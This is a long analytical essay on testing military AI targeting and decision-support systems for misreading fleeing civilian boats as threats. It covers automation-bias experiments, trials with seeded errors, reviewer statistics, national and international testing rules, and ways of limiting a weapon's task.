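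When the robot disagreed, volunteers reversed their answers 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online, even though it had told them that it could make mistakes. Their first answers had been right in 72% and 65% of all rounds. After the robot disagreed, accuracy was only 54% and 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference. Volunteers who were more confident in their first answers were more likely to keep them.

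The volunteers had some reason to defer to the robot. The second picture contained no clue to the answer, and nobody had told them how accurate the robot was, so someone with an unreliable memory might sensibly defer to a machine that seemed more capable. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real targeting. But it resembles the evasion problem in one way, since an officer who sees only a track and a label also has nothing to check the label against.

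*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the preprint of an article published in 2024, reports a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the advice as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

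People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes both good and bad advice, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. With AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those who knew a little and 16% for those who knew most. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. If knowing a little about AI caused the higher rate in that group, a short introduction to AI could make some operators more credulous.

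### Soldiers and trainee officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets who received wrong AI advice switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8% of the time, against 18% for the public. (These rates are not directly comparable with Holbrook and colleagues', which count only rounds where the robot disagreed.)

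Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit the cadets' training. Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no better than the other. A supplier's unfounded claim about testing could affect a crew in the same way.

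The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is probably too high. According to the paper, it covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the paper counts 516 such rounds for the cadets, close to the roughly 524 easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with them. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

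An Australian experiment gives clearer evidence that people can ignore a machine. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting soldiers and watched 12 clips in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. They were to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct AI-style labels, some had wrong ones and some had none.

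The labels had no statistically detectable effect on the decisions. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest another reason: the briefing had warned trainees that labels could be wrong. The clips were also slow and fairly obvious, and only 27 trainees saw the blurred versions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

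Ignoring the labels had a downside. One of the objects was an oddly shaped camera. When a stranger in military clothing held it, trainees correctly held fire only an estimated 32% of the time in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage, according to the paper's statistical model. Those estimates are for clips with wrong labels, but correct labels did not improve the model's estimate for clear footage. (The paper elsewhere describes the trainees as hesitant to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates.) Correct labels might have prevented many of the mistaken shots if the trainees had believed them.

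The largest military experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and explanations of the system's advice reduced this aversion. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports matching results from his own experiment. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, and more detailed information closed the gap. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

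These results count against the assumption that soldiers always trust machines more than people, but they do not show that soldiers catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose officers approve 90% of the wrong targets that human analysts propose and 80% of those that a machine proposes. They trust the machine less but still approve most of its errors. Explanations that make officers more willing to accept advice help only if acceptance of good advice rises more than acceptance of bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

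### How far the results carry over

Trained crews should be better at the task than volunteers, and in these studies greater skill and confidence were associated with less switching. But crews also spend months with the same system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An experiment lasting a few minutes can hardly reproduce the effect of a thousand correct alerts in a row.

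One longer study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then gave them a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. About 48% changed their choice after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and the rate was almost the same for robot and human advisers. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the same adviser recommended the opposite. The dilemma had no correct answer and the study had no comparison group without advice, so some cadets may have changed only because they were asked again. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that familiarity alone makes people resistant to a machine's advice.

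Real stakes could make operators trust a system either less or more. The Israeli results suggest that people become warier of a machine when civilians may die, but fear for their own ship could make a crew readier to believe an alarm. The advice in some of these experiments was also simpler than it may be in service. Kahn and colleagues' cadets received only an identification from a supposed algorithm, whereas a language model can produce fluent arguments for its label, which may persuade people even when the label is wrong.

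Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. The experiment they cite in support was about planning healthy meals, so it doesn't show that the remedy works for decisions to kill. In their own study, volunteers committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, and most still changed it when the advice contradicted it.

### A trial with seeded errors

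Because the published rates vary so widely, a force needs to measure its own crews with its own system. Testers can replay encounters with known outcomes, such as the matched pairs from the software test, on the screens the crew will use. They add known wrong alerts to the replay, among evasive tracks where the system is most likely to err. Half the officers see a given boat with the system's output and half without it, so nobody judges the same boat twice.

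The trial must include both correct and wrong outputs, and both attackers and evaders. The table gives invented results for 100 judgments of each kind.

| Boat | System's output | Officer's possible error | Errors with the output | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless evader | Alert (wrong) | Approves the alert | 60 | 30 |
| Harmless evader | No alert (right) | Treats the boat as a threat | 10 | 30 |
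| Attacker | Alert (right) | Rejects the alert | 10 | 30 |
| Attacker | No alert (wrong) | Fails to react | 70 | 30 |

In the first row, officers catch 40 of the 100 false alarms and accept the other 60. A supplier could truthfully report that human review catches 40% of the system's false alarms. But without the system, officers would have mistaken only 30 of the same boats for threats, so the alerts doubled the number of mistakes.

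In the third row, officers reject only 10 of the 100 correct alerts, so they do better than chance at catching wrong ones. The fourth row measures how much officers relax when the system gives no alert. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this error because their cadets could not revise an answer when they received no advice.

Whether the pair does better than officers alone depends on how often the system is wrong. If it flags a share *w* of harmless evaders, officers who use it will mistake

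60*w* + 10(1 − *w*)

of every 100 evaders for threats. This is less than 30 only if *w* is below 40%. The patrol's original system, which flagged 95% of evaders, would lead officers to make about 58 mistakes, so they would do nearly twice as well with it switched off. With a system that flags only 2% of evaders, they would make 11. By the same reasoning, the pair does better on attackers only if the system misses fewer than a third of them.

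Testers should also vary how long officers have. They could allow three and a half minutes, the time the full check described earlier takes, and then one minute, with comparable boats and screens. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so their results do not isolate the effect of haste. If officers catch 70% of wrong alerts in the longer time and 40% in the shorter, a commander who shortens the review doubles the number they miss, from 30 to 60 in every 100.

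For each alert, the record should include the decision, the time taken, the officer's confidence and the evidence the officer opened first. Results should also be broken down by officer, because one careful person may account for most of the catches. Even if the judgments are independent, 40 catches in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 30% to 50%.

The test should use about the same mix of right and wrong alerts as the crew will meet in service. Officers who see too many errors may start to ignore the system, as the Australian trainees did, and those who see too few may stop checking. Officers who know they are in a trial will probably look harder than usual, so they are likely to catch a larger share of errors than they would in service. Inserting unannounced errors into routine simulator shifts would give a more realistic figure. Nobody should insert them into live operations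 where a crew could act on one before the testers stop it.

### Adding a second reviewer

If a force finds that its reviewer misses 60 of every 100 wrong alerts, it may add a second reviewer. This will help less if both reviewers tend to miss the same alerts. Suppose 100 boats are wrongly flagged, and 50 of them have fishing nets visible on camera. Each reviewer notices the nets 80% of the time, and so would catch 40 of the wrong alerts working alone. The other 50 boats show nothing that contradicts the alert, and neither reviewer catches any of them. The first reviewer misses 10 of the boats with nets and all 50 of the others. The second catches 8 of those 10, so 52 wrong alerts still pass. If all the alerts were equally easy to catch and each reviewer independently caught 40%, 36 would pass.

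The general rule is simple. Let *m* be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular wrong alert. If two reviewers have the same chance of missing each alert, and neither influences the other, the share that both miss is

average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

In the example, *m* is 0.2 for half of the alerts and 1 for the other half. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.16, so both reviewers miss 0.6² + 0.16 = 0.52 of the alerts. The variance cannot be negative, so two such reviewers never both miss a smaller share of the alerts than the simple calculation gives, and the two figures are equal only when every alert is equally hard to catch.

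The result may be worse if the second reviewer also sees that the first has approved the alert. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, volunteers became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although it agreed at random. A colleague's approval could have a similar effect. If it halves the second reviewer's chance of noticing the nets, that reviewer catches only four wrong alerts and 56 still pass.

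Different evidence helps much more than a second look at the same screen. Suppose the second reviewer cannot see the alert or the first decision, but listens to the crew's replies by radio. If the replies reveal 80% of the harmless boats without visible nets and none of the others, the second reviewer also catches 40 of the original 100. The first reviewer could not have caught any of these 40, so only 20 wrong alerts pass.

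Adding a second reviewer also leads to more correct alerts being rejected if either person can veto an alert. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct alerts, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they reject 19%. Testers should therefore run the trial with both reviewers in place and count the errors that get through, instead of multiplying their individual error rates.

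## Applying existing and proposed testing standards

Armed forces could run trials like these now, but few rules require them to. Most rules require some kind of test but don't specify who must be included.

The patrol's original system is a convenient test case for each rule. It flags 95% of harmless evaders, yet it scored 97% in a supplier's test that included only attackers and ordinary boats. If a rule would let a supplier win approval for that system using that test, the rule does not cover evasion.

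### Legal reviews of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds all parties to the protocol, including Britain. The United States is not a party and reviews its weapons under Pentagon rules. In a debate transcribed by the United Nations, Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties have none.

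The phrase "some or all circumstances" helps with the evasion problem because it lets a lawyer approve a weapon for one setting only. A gun that fires at whatever the patrol's system flags might be lawful in waters that civilians have left and unlawful off a fishing coast. But Article 36 prescribes no test, so the lawyer depends on engineers' figures. A lawyer who receives the supplier's 97% figure and doesn't ask which boats were in the sample may well approve the gun for both places. States can keep their reviews secret, so outsiders would probably not notice the mistake.

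Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision support. A program that draws a box around a boat is not a weapon, but soldiers who choose targets with its help may be using it as a means of warfare. The Geneva expert group's report of September 2026 could widen the duty to review. Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk! that earlier drafts counted only "functionally integrated" components as part of an autonomous weapon. That would have excluded a weather station that helps a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The final wording covers components "operating together", which might include any sensor or program that can feed such a weapon, and each of these might then need a review. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this. A coastguard's interdiction aid stays outside the article as long as nobody uses it in warfare.

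Software updates can change a system after it has passed review. Britain's delegate in Geneva wanted a new review after any change with a "material" impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and the chair used the word in his next draft. Whether a change looks material depends on what the reviewer measures. Suppose a system flags 90% of threats, 2% of evaders and 0.1% of ordinary boats, and an update makes it flag 40% of evaders. With the earlier mix of traffic, overall accuracy falls by only 1.8 percentage points, because evaders are fewer than one boat in 20, but the share of alerts that are correct falls from about half to 8%. A reviewer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably approve the update.

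### National testing rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, is more specific about testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), testers must ensure that these weapons function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", and that trained operators can readily understand the interface. The directive also requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended to break it off or seek more input from the operator. This resembles abstention, but it works only if the weapon can detect its own uncertainty. The patrol's system would flag the fishermen with full confidence, so it would neither break off the engagement nor seek the operator's input.

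Testers who follow the directive's phrase "adaptive adversaries" will look for attackers who disguise themselves, and so for threats the system misses. A frightened fisherman is not an adversary, so the test would include him only as part of a "realistic" environment. A team that stages mock attacks on otherwise quiet water could argue that its environment was realistic enough. Teams can therefore test for evasion under the directive, but whether they do depends on how careful they are.

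The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in June 2026, when a Senate committee proposed writing its review process into law. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose software cues or ranks targets for an operator, but does not clearly cover a separate platform such as Maven. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of military uses, rather than autonomy itself. If that is right, the directive, the Pentagon's best-known rule, concentrates on the less urgent issue.

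DoD Manual 5000.101, a separate Pentagon manual issued in December 2024, covers some of the remainder. It governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including some that are not weapons. US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. Such a test covers the crew as well as the software, so it could reveal that officers approve most of the false alarms. But the manual sets no permitted error rate for people who flee, so the team again decides whether to include evaders in the test.

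Britain's rule, Joint Service Publication 936, has the widest scope. This Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on dependable AI applies to AI throughout defence, including decision support. It would cover a system such as ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), ASGARD's promoters said it could cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours or days to minutes. The directive requires teams to assess risks and to test a system throughout its life. Ministry staff must follow it, but it leaves them to decide which errors matter for each system. The patrol's system would therefore fail its tests only if someone on the team thought to check whether it could tell evasion from threat.

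NATO has so far published principles rather than tests. In 2021 the allies agreed on six principles for the use of AI, including reliability and bias mitigation, and a revised strategy in 2024 called for shared testing arrangements. These are political commitments, and a system cannot be tested against the reliability principle until someone sets a numerical threshold and specifies which people it applies to.

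All these rules rely on experts who know what to ask, and the United States has been cutting the offices where such experts work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which might have known how local fishermen react to a patrol, lost most of its staff in 2025. Shoker and Dorsey write that Hegseth has also ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military lawyers' corps. A rule that named evaders as a group to test would be weakened less by such cuts, because even an inexperienced official could check whether the results included evaders.

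### The Geneva report

The expert group reached consensus on its September report after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report sets no rules for decision support in general.

The group's draft of December 2025 called for legal reviews, for testing that included "realistic simulations", and for measures against bias in data sets and against automation bias. A later draft dropped the word "realistic". Australia wanted it restored, and Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain thought that simulations were unnecessary when other means could establish how a weapon would perform. Mexico was also willing to add a reference to representativeness, which would have done more for evaders than realism, because a simulation can reproduce waves and radar echoes accurately and still leave out frightened crews.

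The chair told the United Nations meeting preparing the Review Conference that the final measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects "in different circumstances". A state could reasonably read this as a duty to find out what a weapon does when boats flee, but it could also read it as a duty to write a manual.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), negotiators cut predictability, reliability and the related terms from their report, along with its references to design and development. They also narrowed its scope from international law in general to humanitarian law. Removing the references to development matters because that is when developers introduce mislabelled evaders, long before anyone tests the finished weapon. With the narrower scope, the text also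 offers little to a reviewer whose navy polices smugglers in peacetime.

The list of cuts does not include the measures on bias, which Armenia's delegate had welcomed in the draft of 3 September. These measures may be the most useful part of the text for this problem. A data set in which analysts have recorded fleeing civilians as threats is biased against people who flee, and a reviewer could ask for a check on those grounds. But the December draft required measures against bias only "as much as possible", although Ukraine had wanted a firm obligation.

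None of this is binding, and France and Portugal both reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty. Hours before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that paragraphs using the word "must", including the one on legal reviews, reflected only duties each state already had. Türkiye also put on record that the report should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

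### The decision of 21 November

A Review Conference of the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide what to do with the report. Early on 21 November, the countries agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes the conference president, Julien Thoni, as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

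By September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 voting members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher count halfway through the November conference. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state that objects can block the majority.

Austria argued that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. The ICRC (2026) wanted negotiations to begin in 2027. Russia said that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and claimed that autonomous weapons have big humanitarian advantages. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a basis for a treaty. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according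 to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

Britain and China were less definite. Britain wanted a mandate that could "command broad support", and China supported developing rules as long as everyone could accept the mandate.

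Russia is right that existing law already forbids an attack on fleeing fishermen. But there is no agreed way to find out whether a weapon can comply with that law. A treaty could supply one, but not merely by making the December draft's testing provisions compulsory, because the patrol's system could pass a realistic simulation that included no evaders. For this problem, a rule about who must be included in the test, even in a non-binding text, would be a more useful result of the two years of drafting than a binding duty to test in general.

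Drafters could borrow some scenarios from existing work. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, catalogues realistic situations in which forces might use autonomous weapons. According to UNIDIR's *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026), the scenarios cover air, land and sea, and each comes with questions about compliance with the law. They are aids to legal discussion and have no pass marks. Developers can also read them, so testers should change a scenario's details before using it.

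### Proposed tests and conditions

The most concrete proposal, from Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026), is for pass/fail tests in which targeting software must not recommend a strike when a red cross, red crescent or red crystal is present. These emblems mark medical staff, vehicles and buildings that the law protects. The article reports that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers. Aid convoys need such tests because they resemble military convoys. They travel in organised groups, sometimes in armoured vehicles, and keep in regular contact with armed forces.

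A test like this is easy to understand, and its results are hard to dispute, but it needs a minimum number of trials. If testers show the software only 20 marked vehicles and it recommends no strikes, its error rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

Fighters may exploit the proposal by painting a red cross on a truck. Just Security concedes this but argues that one side's crime does not end the other side's duty to protect civilians. The proposal also limits only what the software recommends, so a soldier who sees gunfire coming from an ambulance can still respond under the ordinary rules.

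Emblem tests would not reveal the flaw in the patrol's system, because fishing boats carry no emblem. The article describes a November 2023 strike on a family fleeing southern Lebanon. After they stopped to load supplies, including jugs of water, and drove on, an Israeli missile hit one of their cars and killed a grandmother and three girls. Outsiders do not know whether an algorithm played any part, but if one did, it could have passed every emblem test and still selected that car.

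Just Security's less prominent suggestion would help more. It would require the regional commander to certify before deployment that testers had validated the system for local humanitarian workers and civilian conditions, which surely include how local people behave when they see a patrol. The Pentagon could also model a test for evasion on the emblem test, so that the software fails if it marks a boat as a threat when the only evidence is that it turned away.

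Shoker and Dorsey argue that states should have to prove a system can operate within the law before they use it. At present, they say, people ask for evidence of harm after a system is in use. Their proposal is for decision-support systems, and it asks evaluators to examine the model together with its data, interface and operators, the command structure and the pace of work. AI companies' own tests do little of this. They mostly compare models in static conditions, and the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover knowledge of the law of war.

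Putting the burden of proof on the state would reveal the gap in the supplier's test. A system that no one has tried on evaders has no recorded errors on them, which looks reassuring when critics have to show harm. If the state had to prove fitness instead, the lack of trials would count against the system, because without them the upper bound on its error rate for evaders is 100%. But the proposal does not specify how much proof is enough. Without a numerical limit, such as the 2% in the patrol's claim, officials could declare almost any result sufficient.

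In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It also wants states to develop common practices for testing, legal review, auditing and review after an operation. It warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. This applies directly to evasion, because villagers who have lived under drones for years may run when they hear a sound that villagers elsewhere ignore.

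The moratorium would keep the patrol's system out of targeting without requiring a test. It would also keep out a system that had passed 149 matched pairs, at least until states had met the conditions for lifting the moratorium. What else it would exclude depends largely on the word "basis". A program that warned the crew of the *Vincennes* that their altitude reports were wrong would have influenced the decision without being its basis, and a sensible moratorium would allow such a program. The briefing deals with military force, so a coastguard could still use the patrol's system to choose boats for boarding.

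The US Senate's proposal is the closest to becoming law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee's Republican majority accepted the draft, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. A reviewer could use these records to check whether a "threat" label rested on anything besides a turn. The committee also wants a repository of failures and near misses.

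On testing, however, the draft repeats the directive's language about realistic environments and adaptive adversaries, so it would write the directive's gap on frightened civilians into law. It also assigns the testing to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut. The provisions were not yet law on 3 December, when Congress was still considering what to include in the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

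### Delay, secrecy and the enemy

Commanders who oppose stricter testing say it takes too long. The patrol's 149 matched pairs require 298 staged encounters, or about 75 days at four a day, before any trial with officers. People may die during that delay if the system would have stopped an attack. But the delay causes deaths only if the system improves on what the crew does without it, and nobody knows that before the test. In the invented trial with seeded errors, the system that flagged 95% of evaders nearly doubled the officers' mistakes about them, so fielding it 75 days early would have led to more of those mistakes.

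Directive 3000.09 already allows the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior officials' review of an autonomous weapon in an emergency, though not the legal review. A similar waiver of evader tests might be tolerable for a system that only cues a camera, but it would be much harder to defend for one that fires.

Frequent updates are a better argument against long tests, because a supplier that changes its software every month will have replaced the tested version before a 75-day trial ends. Testers could rerun recorded encounters on every version, which takes hours, and stage new encounters only when the results for evaders change. They would miss some faults, so a force that cannot accept that risk has to update its software less often.

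Some secrecy is legitimate. Testers have to keep the scenarios from the developer, and an enemy who learns the exact error rates can look for weaknesses. Companies also want to protect their code and data. The December draft accommodated both concerns by making the exchange of legal review practices voluntary. Neither concern justifies withholding whether a force tested the system on evaders, and on how many. The detailed results can go to inspectors with security clearance, much as the Pentagon's test office already gives Congress classified reports.

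The remaining objection is that an opponent that skips testing may field its systems first, and a force under attack by them can't spend a season staging encounters with hired fishermen. Like the argument from speed, this objection is stronger for missile defence than for boats that turn away, because an enemy's haste does not make a fishing crew more dangerous. Human Rights Watch adds that, legally, a force that chooses a faster method cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. Fielding an untested system can also help the enemy, who may learn before the owner does how to make it fire on civilians.

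A buyer can set its own test requirements without waiting for new rules. In March 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held a briefing in Geneva on military procurement. The announcement from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. A navy could write the patrol's claim into its contract and require separate results for evaders and trials run by an independent team. The supplier would then have to meet a requirement that none of the existing standards in the table specifies.

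| Standard | Binding? | What it tests | Does it cover evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Yes, on parties to Additional Protocol I | Whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful; lawyers disagree about decision support | Only if the lawyer asks for results on evaders |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries | Not by name; the wording favours tests for missed threats |
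| Pentagon manual on operational testing | Yes, for the programmes it covers | AI-enabled systems, including some decision support, with typical users | Not by name, but a good field test could reveal the error |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 | Yes, within the Ministry of Defence | All defence AI, including decision support | Left to each team |
| NATO principles | No | No specific test | No |
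| Geneva report of September 2026 | No | Autonomous weapons, through legal review and measures to understand their effects | Not by name; measures against biased data might help |
| Instrument that states agreed in November 2026 to elaborate | Undecided | Autonomous weapons; states have still to write the text | Open |
| Emblem tests | Proposal | Whether targeting software recommends strikes on people or objects with protected emblems | No, though a similar test could |
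| Proof of fitness before deployment | Proposal | Decision support together with its operators and procedures | Yes, if the proof has to include evaders |
| Moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting | Proposal | Nothing until states agree on safeguards | Prevents the error in targeting but not in boarding |
| US Senate committee's provisions | Not law by early December 2026 | Autonomous weapons and military AI, in terms close to Directive 3000.09 | Not by name; records of target selection would help reviewers find the error |

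## Limiting the task so that the distinction matters less

A system that flags 95% of harmless evaders as threats fails any test that includes them, but a navy may still be able to use it. If the system can harm only enemy fighters, or if it only points a camera, mistaking fleeing for attacking does much less harm. A reviewer has to ask whether a proposed limit keeps frightened people out of danger, because the limit may depend on the same faulty recognition that failed the test.

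### Incoming munitions only

The narrowest task for an automatic weapon is shooting down missiles, rockets and shells. A shell has no crew who might take evasive action out of fear, so the system does not have to tell evasion from threat. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) give three reasons why defences such as Phalanx have raised far fewer concerns than newer weapons. These defences stay in one position, their users are beside them and notice when conditions change, and their targets are simple to define. The first reason is weaker for ships, because the five kilometres around a ship may be empty ocean one day and a fishing ground the next.

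The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, describes C-RAM, a system that protects bases from rockets, artillery and mortars. A commander switches it on for limited periods and can stop it at any time. Its computer receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out zones where the system may fire. Bullets that miss destroy themselves. One speaker said there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years. Another said that Iron Dome, a similar Israeli system, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats.

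This limit fails when the system misidentifies a target. In practice, a system ordered to fire only at missiles fires at whatever its software classifies as a missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. But the batteries also fired at two friendly aircraft, having classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, and three airmen died.

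The first aircraft was the British Tornado described earlier. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules of engagement when it misidentified the plane. The crew had therefore stayed within the limit as written.

Commanders then added another limit, which Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only for them to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own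 seeker and found a US Navy F-18 instead. The second look had depended on one officer remembering how other units had set their equipment.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, so only about one in 20,000 ended this way. Yet by Hawley's count, the two aircraft made up 18% of the batteries' 11 engagements. As with the patrol's false alarms, harmless objects so outnumbered threats that even a tiny error rate made a large share of the engagements wrong.

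### Military objects only

A broader limit restricts a weapon to attacking objects such as tanks, radars and warships. In an armed conflict, forces may attack an enemy warship whether it is approaching or leaving, so it matters little if the system misreads a turn. The weapon has to recognise what the object is, but it need not interpret the object's movement.

The campaign group Article 36 shows how limiting the task can fail when a weapon's target profile covers much more than its designers intended. A landmine that explodes under 10 kilograms is meant for soldiers, but a small child also weighs enough to set it off. If a weapon homes in on engine heat, a family's car may fit the profile as well as an armoured vehicle. A narrower profile would spare more cars but miss more of the intended targets. Reviewers should therefore ask for the profile as well as the list of intended targets.

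This limit also does not permit attacks outside an armed conflict. A foreign destroyer is a military object, but nobody may attack it for that reason alone in peacetime. The limit would do little to help the patrol against attackers in speedboats or borrowed fishing boats, because it protects fishermen by leaving small boats to some other defence.

### Area, time and number

A limit on time works by reducing the chance that anyone harmless turns up. If harmless boats stray into a closed area independently, at an average rate of *λ* a day, the chance that at least one does so in *t* days is

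1 − *e*^(−*λt*).

Suppose one boat strays into a weapon's target area every ten days on average. The chance that at least one boat arrives while the weapon is active is 0.4% if it is active for an hour and 95% if it is active for 30 days. A short activation protects people even if the classifier is poor, because there will probably be nobody to misclassify. A 1907 treaty already sets a limit of this kind by prohibiting free-floating contact mines that do not become harmless within an hour, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow notes in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015).

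Declaring an area closed does not empty it. A crew may have left port before the announcement, had an engine failure, or needed the catch badly enough to take the risk. Fighting elsewhere can also drive people out to sea. If that raises the rate to two boats a day, the chance of a boat in a single hour rises from 0.4% to 8%. The closure can also make the error worse, because officers may assume that anyone still inside is hostile. Civilians who enter a closed area keep their protection. The reviewer should ask who checks that the area is empty, and how long before the weapon is switched on they check.

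The cap on engagements that Norway proposed in Geneva would limit the damage from errors, but it would not improve the choice of targets. In the patrol's invented traffic, a weapon capped at three would strike 2.9 harmless boats on average and have a 90% chance of hitting no attacker. A force can also comply with the cap and still make many attacks. Ten weapons capped at three can make 30, and if an officer resets the counter without looking at the results, the cap only briefly delays further attacks. An enemy can also use decoys to exhaust the permitted engagements.

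### Cueing without recommending

The patrol's system could still show officers where to look. It might draw a box around a boat and add "turned 140 degrees, speed doubled", leaving out the word "threat". Both statements come directly from the boat's track, so officers can check them, and neither includes a guess about intent. A closer look also takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even when most alerts are wrong.

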